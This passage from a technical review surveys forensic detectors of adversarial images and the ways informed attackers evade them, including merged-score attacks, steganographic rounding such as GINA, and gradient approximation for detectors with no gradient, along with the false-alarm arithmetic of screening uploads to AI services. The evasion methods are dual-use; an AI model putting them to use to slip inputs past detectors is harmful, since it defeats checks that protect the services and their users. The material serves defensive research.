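Forensic analysts also examine first digits. In many kinds of data, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a rule called Benford's law. About 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Pixel values rarely follow the rule, but the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels do. Zago, Baldissera and colleagues (2021), in *Benford's law*, measured these differences with a pair of standard edge filters, counted the first digits, and calculated how far the counts deviated from the rule.

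FGSM should disturb the first digits because it changes every pixel by the same amount, ε. In a flat area, each edge filter can then return only 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 times ε, so a few first digits become too common. Zago and colleagues attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best threshold separated adversarial from unaltered images with 94.7% accuracy for PGD with an L∞ limit, and 81.8% for PGD with an L2 limit.

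These figures are probably optimistic, since Zago and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold on the same images they used to measure the accuracy. Their FGSM attacks on ImageNet changed pixel values by at least a tenth of the full range (about 25 levels), and they did not test attacks that minimise the change. *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) also builds on Benford's law, but applies it to the classifier's internal responses instead of the image.

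### The frequency spectrum

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). A faint perturbation spread over many frequencies should be easiest to see at the high frequencies, where the waves in natural photographs are weak.

*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector built on this idea. It transforms each colour channel of a 32 by 32 pixel image separately and passes all 3,072 magnitudes to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The researchers attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, kept the adversarial images that fooled it, and trained a separate detector for each attack method on pairs of original and adversarial images. FGSM, PGD and BIM (the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats FGSM in small steps) could change each value by about eight levels. The table gives the AUC, where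 50% is guessing.

| Attack | Magnitudes of the image | Phases of the network's internal responses |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% | 92.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 56.1% | 93.3% |

The image detector could recognise some attacks it hadn't been trained on, which was one advantage over the rich model in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which often failed on unfamiliar attacks. When Harder and colleagues trained the detector on FGSM, BIM or PGD, it detected the other two with an AUC of at least 97%. But these three attacks are closely related, and training on DeepFool didn't help the detector recognise Carlini and Wagner's attack.

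The second column shows that DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack left clear traces inside the network even though they barely altered the image's spectrum. Reading those traces requires white-box access to the classifier. *Feature-Filter* (2021) checks whether the classifier's prediction changes after the defender filters out some of the image's frequency components. It reports catching 98.2% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial images while accepting 89.2% of unaltered ones. Both methods need the classifier, so neither is a forensic test of the image alone.

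Harder and colleagues also tested four frequency bands separately. For BIM, the AUC was 53.8% and 59.0% for the two outer bands but about 98% for the two middle ones. They concluded that adversarial attacks mainly affect middle frequencies. This conclusion depends on how they ordered the frequencies, which the paper doesn't state. A standard Fourier transform puts low frequencies at both ends and the highest in the middle. If they used this order, the two middle bands contain the high frequencies.

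### Smaller changes and larger images

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, tried the method on ImageNet photographs and AutoAttack, a standard test that combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks. They report a detection accuracy of 99.3% for changes of up to eight levels. That figure is only the share of adversarial images caught. The false alarms can be worked out from the F1 score, which the paper also gives. If the test contained equal numbers of adversarial and unaltered images, then

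F1 = 2c / (1 + c + a)

where c is the share of adversarial images caught and a is the share of unaltered images flagged.

| Largest change, in levels | Attack succeeds | Adversarial images caught | Unaltered images flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 91.3% | 45% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.0% | 67% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 56.3% | 55% |

With changes of one level, the attack fooled the network almost every time, and the detector did no better than chance. On the small CIFAR-10 images, changes of that size fooled the network only half the time. Attackers can therefore use fainter changes on larger images, which offsets some of the benefit the detector gets from having more pixels to examine.

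This result is poor compared with that of SRNet, which detected more than 90% of PGD images with far fewer false alarms, even though the changes were much fainter. The likely reason is that Fourier magnitudes still contain the picture's content, which varies much more between photographs than a small perturbation does. Steganalysers suppress the content first and examine what is left.

A second study, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021), varied image size. The false alarms in this table are again calculated from the F1 scores.

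| ImageNet image size | PGD: caught / false alarms | Carlini and Wagner: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 88% / 36% | 52% / 52% |
| 64 by 64 | 96% / 36% | 54% / 54% |
| 128 by 128 | 97% / 17% | 59% / 59% |

PGD was easier to detect in larger images because it limits the change to each pixel, so the total L2 change grows with image size. Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the total change small at any size. At all three sizes, the detector flagged the same share of unaltered images as of images altered by this attack, so it did no better than chance. The results for DeepFool show the same pattern.

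A version that used magnitudes from inside the network also performed close to chance on both attacks, whereas *SpectralDefense* had done much better on them with phases. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack with a limit of eight levels is unrealistically strong as a benchmark, because even a simple detector catches it, while other attacks succeed as often and are much harder to detect. The same argument applies to forensic detectors tested only on PGD with that limit, which is an easy test.

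A later detector that combines information about position and frequency did better. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports accuracy and F1 scores above 90% for 9 of 15 combinations of attack and classifier on ImageNet.

### Attacks that enter through image processing

Many systems resize an image before classifying it, and attackers can exploit this step. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters selected pixels of a large image so that a different picture appears when the system shrinks it. The altered pixels are regularly spaced, which produces peaks in the frequency spectrum. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) uses these peaks to detect the attack. An ordinary adversarial perturbation lacks this regular spacing, so a peak detector would have no predictable peaks to detect.

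Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, studied an attack hidden in the weights of a super-resolution model, a network that turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. The enlarged images look normal, but a classifier mislabels them, for example identifying a war plane as a trailer truck. The image detector from *SpectralDefense* had an AUC between 0.95 and 0.98 on three such models when it was trained and tested on the same model.

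Their own detector replaces the full spectrum with 256 averages, one for each distance from the lowest frequency. It had an AUC of 0.997 on two of the models, EDSR and SwinIR, and 0.926 on the third, SRCNN. But after training only on EDSR and SwinIR, it classified every adversarial SRCNN image as clean. The attacks on EDSR and SwinIR added power at the highest frequencies, whereas the attack on SRCNN mostly reduced it. A spectral detector can therefore learn a change that is reversed in attacks on another model, even when the attacker's aim is the same.

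### Learned residuals and identifying the attack

Schöttle and colleagues' filter used fixed weights to predict a pixel from its neighbours. A constrained convolution layer, introduced for detecting edited images, learns these weights during training. It fixes the centre weight at −1 and makes the others add up to 1, so its output is always the predicted value minus the actual value. The network therefore learns from these residuals rather than from what the picture shows. *MMFusion* (2023) combines several forensic filters to detect and locate edits. A constrained layer should respond to adversarial changes for the same reason SRNet does, but there seems to be no published test of this.

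Researchers have, however, used learned residuals for attribution, or identifying the attack that produced an image. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, trained a network to tell apart FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was between 50% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing, depending on the classifier under attack and how the attacks measured distance. FGSM was usually the easiest to recognise, and the network often confused the other two. It could not reliably identify an attack's settings, such as how far DeepFool overshot the boundary.

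Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) got much better results in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* by estimating the perturbation first. One network reconstructs the clean image, and subtracting the reconstruction from the received image leaves a residual. A second network takes the received image and the residual as input and classifies the image as clean or as the product of one of five attacks.

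| Images | From the image alone | With the estimated residual | With the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels) | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the system with the estimated residual correctly identified every clean image and 96.6% of the adversarial images made with the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. This is far better than the Fourier detectors, but if the researchers didn't round the adversarial images to whole pixel values, the fractional values may have helped, which is the problem Bonnet and colleagues raised.

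Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, estimated the perturbation without training a network for this. They compressed the adversarial image with JPEG, which removes some of the perturbation, and subtracted the compressed version from the adversarial image. A classifier then distinguished 17 classes, made up of four attacks at four strengths each and a universal patch. Its accuracy was 85% with the JPEG residual and 99.4% with the true perturbation, compared with 6% for guessing.

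All three studies tested their classifiers only on attacks used in training, and two left out clean images. These classifiers would label an unknown attack as one they were trained on. The attacks are also available in public software, so identifying the algorithm is weak evidence of who used it. Dotter and colleagues present attribution as one clue to combine with other evidence about an attacker's methods.

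### Patches and copied regions

An adversarial patch changes only a small connected area of an image, often drastically. Schöttle and colleagues suggested that their filter would miss attacks on large connected areas, and that methods for detecting copy-move forgery might catch them. In a copy-move forgery, someone copies part of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image, for example to hide an object. *Boosting Image Forgery Detection using Resampling Features and Copy-move analysis* (2018) describes the usual detection method, which divides the image into overlapping blocks and looks for pairs that match.

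Nobody appears to have shown that copy-move detection works on adversarial patches. There is good reason to doubt that it would, because an attacker normally computes a patch from the classifier's gradients, so the patch has no matching original elsewhere in the image. *Image forgery detection based on the fusion of machine learning and block-matching* (2013) notes that identical regions are very rare in untouched photographs, so a match is strong evidence of copying, but that finding no match doesn't rule out content pasted from another source. A copy-move detector might catch an attacker who used the same patch twice in one image, but a single patch would give it nothing to match.

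Sensor noise is a more promising trace for a patch pasted into a digital photograph, because the pasted area would lack the camera's noise pattern. It would not help with a printed patch, such as one stuck on a road sign, because the camera records the patch with the same sensor noise, demosaicing grid and compression as the rest of the picture.

Detectors trained on image residuals have worked against digital patches. In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) subtracted a denoised copy of each CIFAR-10 image from the original and trained a small network on the difference. The patches covered at most 6.25% of the image. The table shows how the detector performed against PGD attackers who didn't know about it.

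| Largest change inside the patch | Attack fools the classifier | AUC | False alarms when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 15.9% | 93.4% | 25.8% |
| 16 levels | 25.6% | 98.2% | 6.7% |
| 64 levels | 62.8% | 99.95% | 0.03% |
| No limit | 82.2% | 99.99% | 0% |

The patches that were hardest to detect rarely fooled the classifier. The results for whole-image attacks were worse for the defender, since even faint changes fooled the network almost every time. To deal with tiny patches, Arvinte and colleagues added a second rule that rejects images the classifier is unsure about. With both rules, the detector missed only 2 of 300 successful attacks that altered a single pixel.

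These averages assume that the attacker places the patch at random. Arvinte and colleagues also considered an attacker who tries many positions and needs only one to go undetected. At the default setting, only 8% of images withstood every attempt. A stricter setting protected about half of the images but flagged 17% of unaltered ones.

*Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026) looks for patches in face verification by comparing perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when two pictures look alike. It reports a patch if the codes differ in more than five places or if any of several other checks raises an alarm. These checks include structural similarity, contour analysis and a change in the classifier's label. The hash comparison needs a second version of the picture, so it suits a system that already holds a trusted copy. Combining the checks this way should catch more patches,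 but each extra check can also add false alarms.

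## Can an attacker who knows the forensic test avoid it?

An attacker who knows the forensic test can usually avoid it. Researchers who tried to evade a particular detector nearly always succeeded, and in most cases the altered images still looked normal. The high detection rates for adversarial images mostly come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the detector. It is less clear how much retraining a detector on the evasive images restores its performance.

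### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

Liu and colleagues expected their steganalysis detector to resist an informed attacker because it isn't a neural network. An attacker can join a neural classifier and a neural detector into one larger network and follow its gradient, which Liu and colleagues call a secondary attack. Their detector instead counts residual patterns and passes the counts to an ensemble of linear classifiers. They argued that a secondary attack "cannot be directly performed" on this design, but they didn't try one and described it as an open problem.

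The secondary attacks come from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but not its trained parameters.

An attacker can target a classifier and a detector together by merging their outputs into one list of scores, with one score for each ordinary class and one for "adversarial". The "adversarial" score is (z + 1) times the highest ordinary score, where z is the detector's output and is positive when the detector raises an alarm. If the highest ordinary score is 10, "adversarial" scores 12 when z is 0.2, which makes it the top score, but only 7 when z is −0.3. An image whose top score belongs to the attacker's chosen class therefore fools both systems, and a standard attack can search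 for one.

The table shows how much, on average, the attacker had to change an MNIST digit to fool the classifier and evade four of the detectors.

| Detector | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 2.26 |
| Separate neural network | 2.31 |
| Disagreement when parts of the classifier switch off at random | 3.68 |
| Density of similar training images, measured inside the classifier | 3.81 |

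The extra class and the separate network each caught about 98% of the adversarial digits made by an attacker unaware of them. An informed attacker evaded them every time with changes only 10% to 13% larger. The changes needed to evade the last two detectors were barely visible on MNIST. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the attacker evaded every detector without making a visible change.

Several of the ten detectors used statistics instead of a second neural network, but they could be evaded too. One used principal component analysis, in which adversarial digits had unusually large values in the directions where normal digits vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are nearly always black until an attack brightens them. An attacker can avoid changing the image in those directions, and the difference didn't appear on CIFAR-10 at all.

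The detector that switches off parts of the classifier at random was harder to beat. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images in the first attack, which used the merged scores. The attackers then searched for images that many fixed versions of the randomised network all assigned to the wrong class, and this succeeded 98% of the time. A designer who had tried only the first attack would have reported a fairly robust defence. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, argue that this happens often because weak attacks miss adversarial examples that exist. They propose a test that identifies weak attacks by slightly modifying the network.

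### Attacking a detector that has no gradient

The detector of Liu and colleagues has no useful gradient because its pattern counts change in jumps. *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier* (Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues, 2023) uses a smaller feature set from the same family, which divides each residual by 4.5 and rounds the result to −1, 0 or 1. Residuals of 2.0 and 2.2, for example, both become 0. Small changes to a pixel therefore usually leave the counts unchanged, and the gradient is zero.

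An attacker can get around this by raising one pixel by a full level, running the detector again and recording how its score changes, then doing the same for every other pixel. For a grey-scale image of 224 by 224 pixels, one estimate takes 50,176 runs. This is slow, but it requires no knowledge of the detector's internals. Forensics researchers had used this method against this family of features in 2017, so the problem Liu and colleagues called open already had a partial answer.

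Lorch and colleagues found a faster way for an attacker with white-box access to avoid the test. They replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation that splits each residual between the possible values. In a simplified version with a single residual and a moderate steepness setting, a residual of 2.0 counts 63% towards 0 and 36% towards 1. At 2.2, the shares are 53% and 47%. The attacker can therefore use the approximation to work out which way to move the pixel, but whether the image passes still depends on the original counts.

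This attack needed smaller changes than the pixel-by-pixel method, but detectors with these hand-made features were still harder to evade than detectors with learned features. Liu and colleagues were therefore right that their design makes an attack harder, though not impossible. Their weighted features complicate an attack because the weights come from a map of the pixels an attack is likely to change. An attacker could probably treat this map as fixed, since Liu and colleagues found it to be very similar for an image and its adversarial version.

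Lorch and colleagues also examined a detector similar to the 1½-detector that Quiring and colleagues used for watermarks. It has two one-class models instead of one, and a final model merges all the outputs. Earlier tests had shown that fooling one model was often enough, even though an attacker should have to fool them all. In some settings, the combination was even less robust than the two-class model alone. Lorch and colleagues blamed the final model, whose region of acceptable outputs had the wrong size and shape, and got better results by replacing it with simple thresholds.

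### Rounding as a way to hide

An attacker can also avoid a steganalyser by using steganography. An image file stores whole numbers, so the attacker has to round the perturbation. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) showed that plain rounding often destroys an attack, and presented a method that preserves the wrong label. In later work with SRNet, Bonnet and colleagues used the choice of how to round to make the image harder to detect.

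Suppose the attack wants to change pixel value i by the fraction pᵢ. The attacker has to choose a whole number ℓᵢ instead. Steganographers have formulas for the cost wᵢ(ℓᵢ), which estimates how noticeable that change would be to a steganalyst. The attacker then solves

minimise Σ wᵢ(ℓᵢ) subject to L(ℓ) < 0

where L is the logarithm of the correct class's probability minus that of the wrong class. L is negative when the classifier prefers the wrong class, so the constraint keeps the image adversarial.

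The attacker chooses each ℓᵢ from d whole numbers around pᵢ. If pᵢ is 0.6, d = 2 allows 0 and 1, while d = 4 allows −1, 0, 1 and 2. There are far too many combinations to test them all. Bonnet and colleagues therefore treat L as linear near the attacked image, which lets them choose every ℓᵢ separately by minimising

wᵢ(ℓᵢ) + λ · gᵢ · ℓᵢ

Here gᵢ is the rate at which L rises as the pixel value increases, and λ is the weight given to fooling the classifier. A binary search finds the smallest λ for which the real classifier still gives the wrong label.

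Suppose an attack would raise two pixels by 0.6 each, and both are equally useful for fooling the classifier. One is in a smooth sky, where the natural noise has a variance of 1, and the other is in grass, where the variance is 16. One of the cost formulas is the squared change to the pixel, ℓ², divided by this variance. Plain rounding raises both pixels by 1, for a total cost of 1 + 1/16, or about 1.06. Raising only the grass pixel, by 2, has about the same effect on the classifier and a cost of 4/16 = 0.25. This increases the L2 change from 1.4 to 2 but makes it harder to detect.

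Bonnet and colleagues tried three sets of costs. HILL derives them from simple filters, and MiPOD uses the formula in the example. GINA starts from costs like MiPOD's and also coordinates neighbouring changes. It divides the image into twelve interleaved parts, four for each colour, and processes them in turn. If the changes already made nearby are upward on average, the cost of another upward change falls to a ninth of its usual value.

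The table shows results for PGD attacks on EfficientNet-b0, with SRNet set to a 5% false positive rate. The last column is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of images that SRNet missed.

| Rounding method | d | Attack fools the classifier | Mean L2 change | SRNet catches | Attack evades both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steganography | 2 | 88.0% | 84 | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| HILL | 4 | 88.8% | 105 | 85.5% | 12.9% |
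| MiPOD | 4 | 88.2% | 114 | 82.6% | 15.3% |
| GINA | 2 | 88.0% | 168 | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| GINA | 4 | 88.2% | 232 | 20.7% | 69.9% |

The text of the paper gives the 69.9% for d = 2, but the detection rates show that it belongs to d = 4.

HILL and MiPOD, which mainly choose where to make changes, helped the attacker only a little. Most of the effect came from GINA, which coordinates the direction of the changes. This fits the way steganalysis works, because when neighbouring pixels all rise together, each one still matches a prediction made from the others, as in the patch of nine equal pixels that Schöttle and colleagues' filter can't detect.

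The size of the change mattered much less. An L2 change of 232 typically alters a pixel value by about 0.6 levels, which gives a PSNR of about 53 dB and is too small to see. SRNet had detected more than 90% of FGSM images with changes of a similar size.

The attacker in this experiment never used SRNet and did not need its parameters or outputs, because the costs come from general knowledge of steganography. The same images reduced the colour rich model's detection rate from 81.2% to 3.8%. That is below its false positive rate, so the model flagged adversarial images less often than untouched photographs.

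Adversarial training becomes more useful when the detector misses most attacks, because the classifier's own robustness then matters more. In a system with a detector, the adversarially trained EfficientNet had been weaker than the ordinary one against ordinary PGD images. With GINA and d = 4, however, the attack evaded both defences on 61.7% of images for the adversarially trained network, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary one.

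### What would retraining change?

Bonnet and colleagues' conclusion that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender is premature, because they trained SRNet only on FGSM images with ordinary rounding and left retraining to future work. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022) extended their rounding method to JPEG files in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, and *Forensics Through Stega Glasses* presents steganographic rounding as effective counter-forensics. Published tests of SRNet retrained on GINA images are hard to find.

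The nearest evidence comes from steganography, where retraining more than halved the errors of the neural steganalyser that Tang and colleagues had fooled. A retrained SRNet would probably also recover much of its performance, because GINA images contain nearly three times as much change as ordinary PGD images, and a network could learn the pattern of coordinated changes across neighbouring pixels and colour channels. But the attacker could then adapt again, so a single round of retraining wouldn't settle whether the test can be avoided.

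Game theory is one way to analyse this back and forth. Suppose an embedder must hide one change in either grass or sky, and a steganalyst can examine only one of them closely. The table gives the chance of detection.

| | Steganalyst examines grass | Steganalyst examines sky |
|---|---|---|
| Change in grass | 30% | 0% |
| Change in sky | 0% | 60% |

The embedder's best plan is to choose at random, using grass two-thirds of the time and sky one-third. The steganalyst then detects 20% of the changes by examining either grass (⅔ × 30%) or sky (⅓ × 60%). If the embedder always used grass, where changes are harder to detect, the steganalyst would always examine it and detect 30%. Choosing grass and sky equally often is no better, because the steganalyst would examine the sky and again detect 30%. The steganalyst should also examine grass two-thirds of the time. Neither side can then do better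 by changing only its own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

The embedder should therefore prefer places where changes are hard to see, but its choice of places should not be predictable. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that retraining was much more effective when the same positions were steered in every image. Bonnet and colleagues point out that steganographic embedding is random, whereas an adversarial attack always produces the same result from the same image. An attacker who expects the detector to adapt might therefore benefit from some randomness.

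Omego, Rahman and Nebel (2024), in *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, describe a game of the same size, in which one side (the "defender") decides whether to hide its messages and the other decides whether to look for them. They use the equilibrium to estimate financial losses. They also review earlier games, some of which show that an embedder can do better by adapting its changes to the image's content than by ignoring it. If the embedder changes each pixel independently, a simple linear detector can be the best response, but the embedder's best strategy is much harder to work out. GINA's changes depend on one another, so that result doesn't apply to it.

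For real images, researchers have to approximate the game. Bernard describes a min-max method, which rates each possible stego image by the highest suspicion score any detector gives it and picks the image with the lowest rating. If two detectors give one image scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and another image 0.5 and 0.5, the embedder picks the second. To search for such images efficiently, Bernard made the embedding step differentiable, so that the search can follow gradients as an adversarial attack does.

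### Attacks on forensic networks

Many forensic detectors are now neural networks, and adversarial examples fool them too. Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, tested four detectors that look for blurring, JPEG compression, resizing and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Three were neural networks, and the fourth was a support vector machine classifier that used SPAM-type features.

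The attack used FGSM to change every pixel of the edited images by one level. The table shows how many edited images each detector still caught when the attack used only the first network's gradient. Before the attack, every detector had caught more than 98% of them.

| Edit | Attacked network | SPAM features | Second small network | Xception, a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blurring | 0% | 0.19% | 0% | 3.5% |
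| JPEG at quality 70 | 0% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 10.2% |
| Enlarging by half | 0% | 0.02% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 0% | 86.7% | 45.4% | 10.5% |
| Median filter, 7 by 7 | 0% | 99.2% | 99.96% | 26.6% |

The attack on the first network also defeated the detector with hand-made features on three kinds of edit. This is weaker evidence against relying on a missing gradient than it looks, because part of the result has a simpler explanation. Blurring removes fine detail, and changing every pixel by one level puts fine detail back. Random noise might therefore have hidden the blurring too, but the results don't include that comparison. More noise wouldn't help an attacker evade a detector of adversarial images, because such a detector looks for added noise.

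Median filtering was harder to hide from detectors that the attacker hadn't targeted. Gragnaniello and colleagues suggest that the noise exploited weaknesses in the attacked network without restoring the natural structure of the image. They therefore trained another network to undo the filter's traces. The best version reduced the detection rate below 50% for all four detectors, including those with hand-designed features. Restoring natural statistics is closer to what a steganographer does, and it relies less on the flaws of one detector.

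Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, tested whether attacks on one forensic network also work on another. They trained two kinds of network on images from two collections to detect resizing or median filtering. They then attacked one network and tested the attacked images on another that differed in design, training images or both.

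The attacks fooled the original network at least 98% of the time. In 26 of the 32 comparisons, they fooled the other network at most 18% of the time, and often almost never. In the other six, which all used the stronger version of an attack, they succeeded between 69% and 94% of the time. Five of those six used a repeated FGSM attack that changed each pixel by about 2.5 levels on average (a PSNR of 40 dB).

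Barni and colleagues conclude that attacks on forensic networks generally don't transfer, unlike attacks on ordinary image classifiers. If so, keeping the detector secret would give real protection. But the stronger FGSM attack transferred in all four of their median-filtering tests, though in only one of the four resizing tests, so much of the apparent protection depends on attacks stopping just past the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner had seen the same effect with a neural detector of adversarial images. Attacks that barely crossed the boundary transferred 84% of the time to a second copy trained on different data, and pushing them further raised this to 98%.

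Counter-forensics can also plant false evidence. Boato, De Natale and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that hides a real forgery from a forensic detector and makes the detector report a false one elsewhere in the image. *SpoC Spoofing Camera Fingerprints* (2021) presents a network that adds the traces of a chosen camera model to computer-generated images, without targeting a particular detector. All the classifiers in its tests attributed the images to that camera model. Finding the expected camera traces therefore doesn't prove that a picture is authentic.

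### Is detection really the easier task?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial images is closely linked to classifying them correctly. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier.

The proof considers a system that can either label an image or reject it. The system is robust for an image at distance ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects:

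1. If the system labels the image, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of that image for one the system accepts, and use its label.

This classifier is correct whenever the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2. The search always finds an accepted image, because the system accepts the unaltered image, which lies within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered image, and so within ε of the unaltered one. By assumption, the system correctly labels every accepted image in that range.

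Suppose a picture has a single pixel with an unaltered value of 100, and the system is robust to changes of up to 8 levels. An attacker changes the pixel to 104, and the system rejects the altered picture. The search then covers the values from 100 to 108. It can always use 100, and every accepted value in the range has the correct label because none is more than 8 away from 100.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε, which rejects an image if the classifier labels any other image within ε/2 differently. The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

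Designers can use this result to check whether a claim is plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% accuracy, counting rejected attacks as successes, for L2 changes of up to 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. This was mainly because most of their designers had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they applied to all attacks.

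Tramèr acknowledges a weak point in the argument. The search in step 2 is usually impossible to carry out for a neural network, so the classifier is only theoretical. Someone could accept a detector's claim and reply that a classifier with unlimited computing time might well be as good as the claim implies. Tramèr's answer, which is evidence rather than proof, is that robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

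Results from defences with mathematical guarantees support the link between detection and classification. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% accuracy for L∞ changes of up to 8 levels. The best certified classifier reached 39% for changes of up to 4 levels, almost exactly what the theorem predicts.

Detection is therefore easier than robust classification, but only by a factor of two in the size of the change, at least for defenders who want protection against every small change. The theorem doesn't apply to a detector meant only to catch attackers who don't know about it, and such a detector can still be useful. It also doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality that the proof requires.

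The same kind of check exposes a problem in the results of Schöttle and colleagues. Their filter and adversarially trained network together were right at least 96% of the time, even when each pixel of an MNIST digit could change by up to 0.5. But changes of that size can turn every digit into the same uniformly grey image. The filter predicts flat areas perfectly, so it would almost certainly let this image through. The network can give it only one label, which would be wrong for about nine digits in ten. The PGD attack didn't produce this image because it targeted only the network.

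### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests with informed attackers have concentrated on other defences, with attacks designed for classifiers that give random answers (a topic in Audigier and colleagues' 2026 report) and for systems that monitor queries. Comparable tests of the newest detectors for vision transformers and vision-language models are hard to find. Researchers have tested several of those detectors on attacks that weren't in the training data, but an unfamiliar attack is easier to detect than one designed to evade the detector.

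Wan and Yang's detector, VoteAlign, caught nearly all successful PGD attacks that changed pixel values by up to three levels, with very few false alarms. If it did as well against every possible attack of that size, Tramèr's theorem would give a classifier that loses hardly any accuracy to changes of up to one and a half levels. The ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison was right only 55% of the time under changes of a single level. Classifiers have improved since then, but the gap is so large that VoteAlign would probably catch a smaller share of attacks by someone who knows about it than of ordinary PGD attacks.

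## Would forensic screening work on images sent to AI services?

Forensic screening could help an AI service, but the detectors published so far raise too many false alarms to be the only basis for blocking images. In a typical laboratory test, half of the images are hostile, and all the test images come from the same source as the training images. A real service receives mostly harmless pictures from many cameras. Users have edited them in unknown ways, and other platforms have often resized and compressed them.

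### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one uploaded image in 10,000 is hostile, and the service's detector catches 94% of hostile images but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Bonnet and colleagues got roughly these detection and false-alarm rates with SRNet on adversarial images. Out of a million uploads, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 94 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless images, or about 530 false alarms for each hostile image caught.

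If r is the share of uploads that are hostile, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the number of false alarms per hit is

F · (1 − r) / (D · r)

Raising D to 100% would still leave about 500 false alarms per hit, so only a much lower F solves the problem.

| False positive rate | False alarms per hit (D = 94%) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 532 |
| 1% | 106 |
| 0.1% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 |

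For half of all alarms to be correct, the detector can flag at most about one in 10,600 harmless images. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, it can flag at most about one in 96,000.

The share of hostile images is an assumption, and it could be much higher in some settings. If one upload in 100 were hostile, as might happen at a recruitment service where applicants have something to gain, the same detector would raise only about five false alarms for each hostile image it caught.

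The acceptable false positive rate also depends on what happens to a flagged image. Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025), in *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis*, point out that a steganalyst is likely to examine flagged images further, to identify the hiding method and perhaps search for the key, which is laborious. An AI service could respond with less effort, for example by recompressing a flagged image before the model processes it, and might then tolerate a false positive rate of 5%. That rate would almost certainly be too high if the service blocked flagged images, because it would reject one harmless image in 20.

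Wan and Yang's detector raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. If one image in 10,000 were hostile, it would raise about 2.7 false alarms for every hostile image it caught. That rate is close to usable, but it applies only to the kind of attack they trained the detector on.

### Training for very few false alarms

A steganalyser gives each image a score. Ordinary training teaches the network to score cover images below zero and stego images above it, and gives both kinds of error equal weight. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold afterwards, but the network has not learned to separate images well at that higher threshold.

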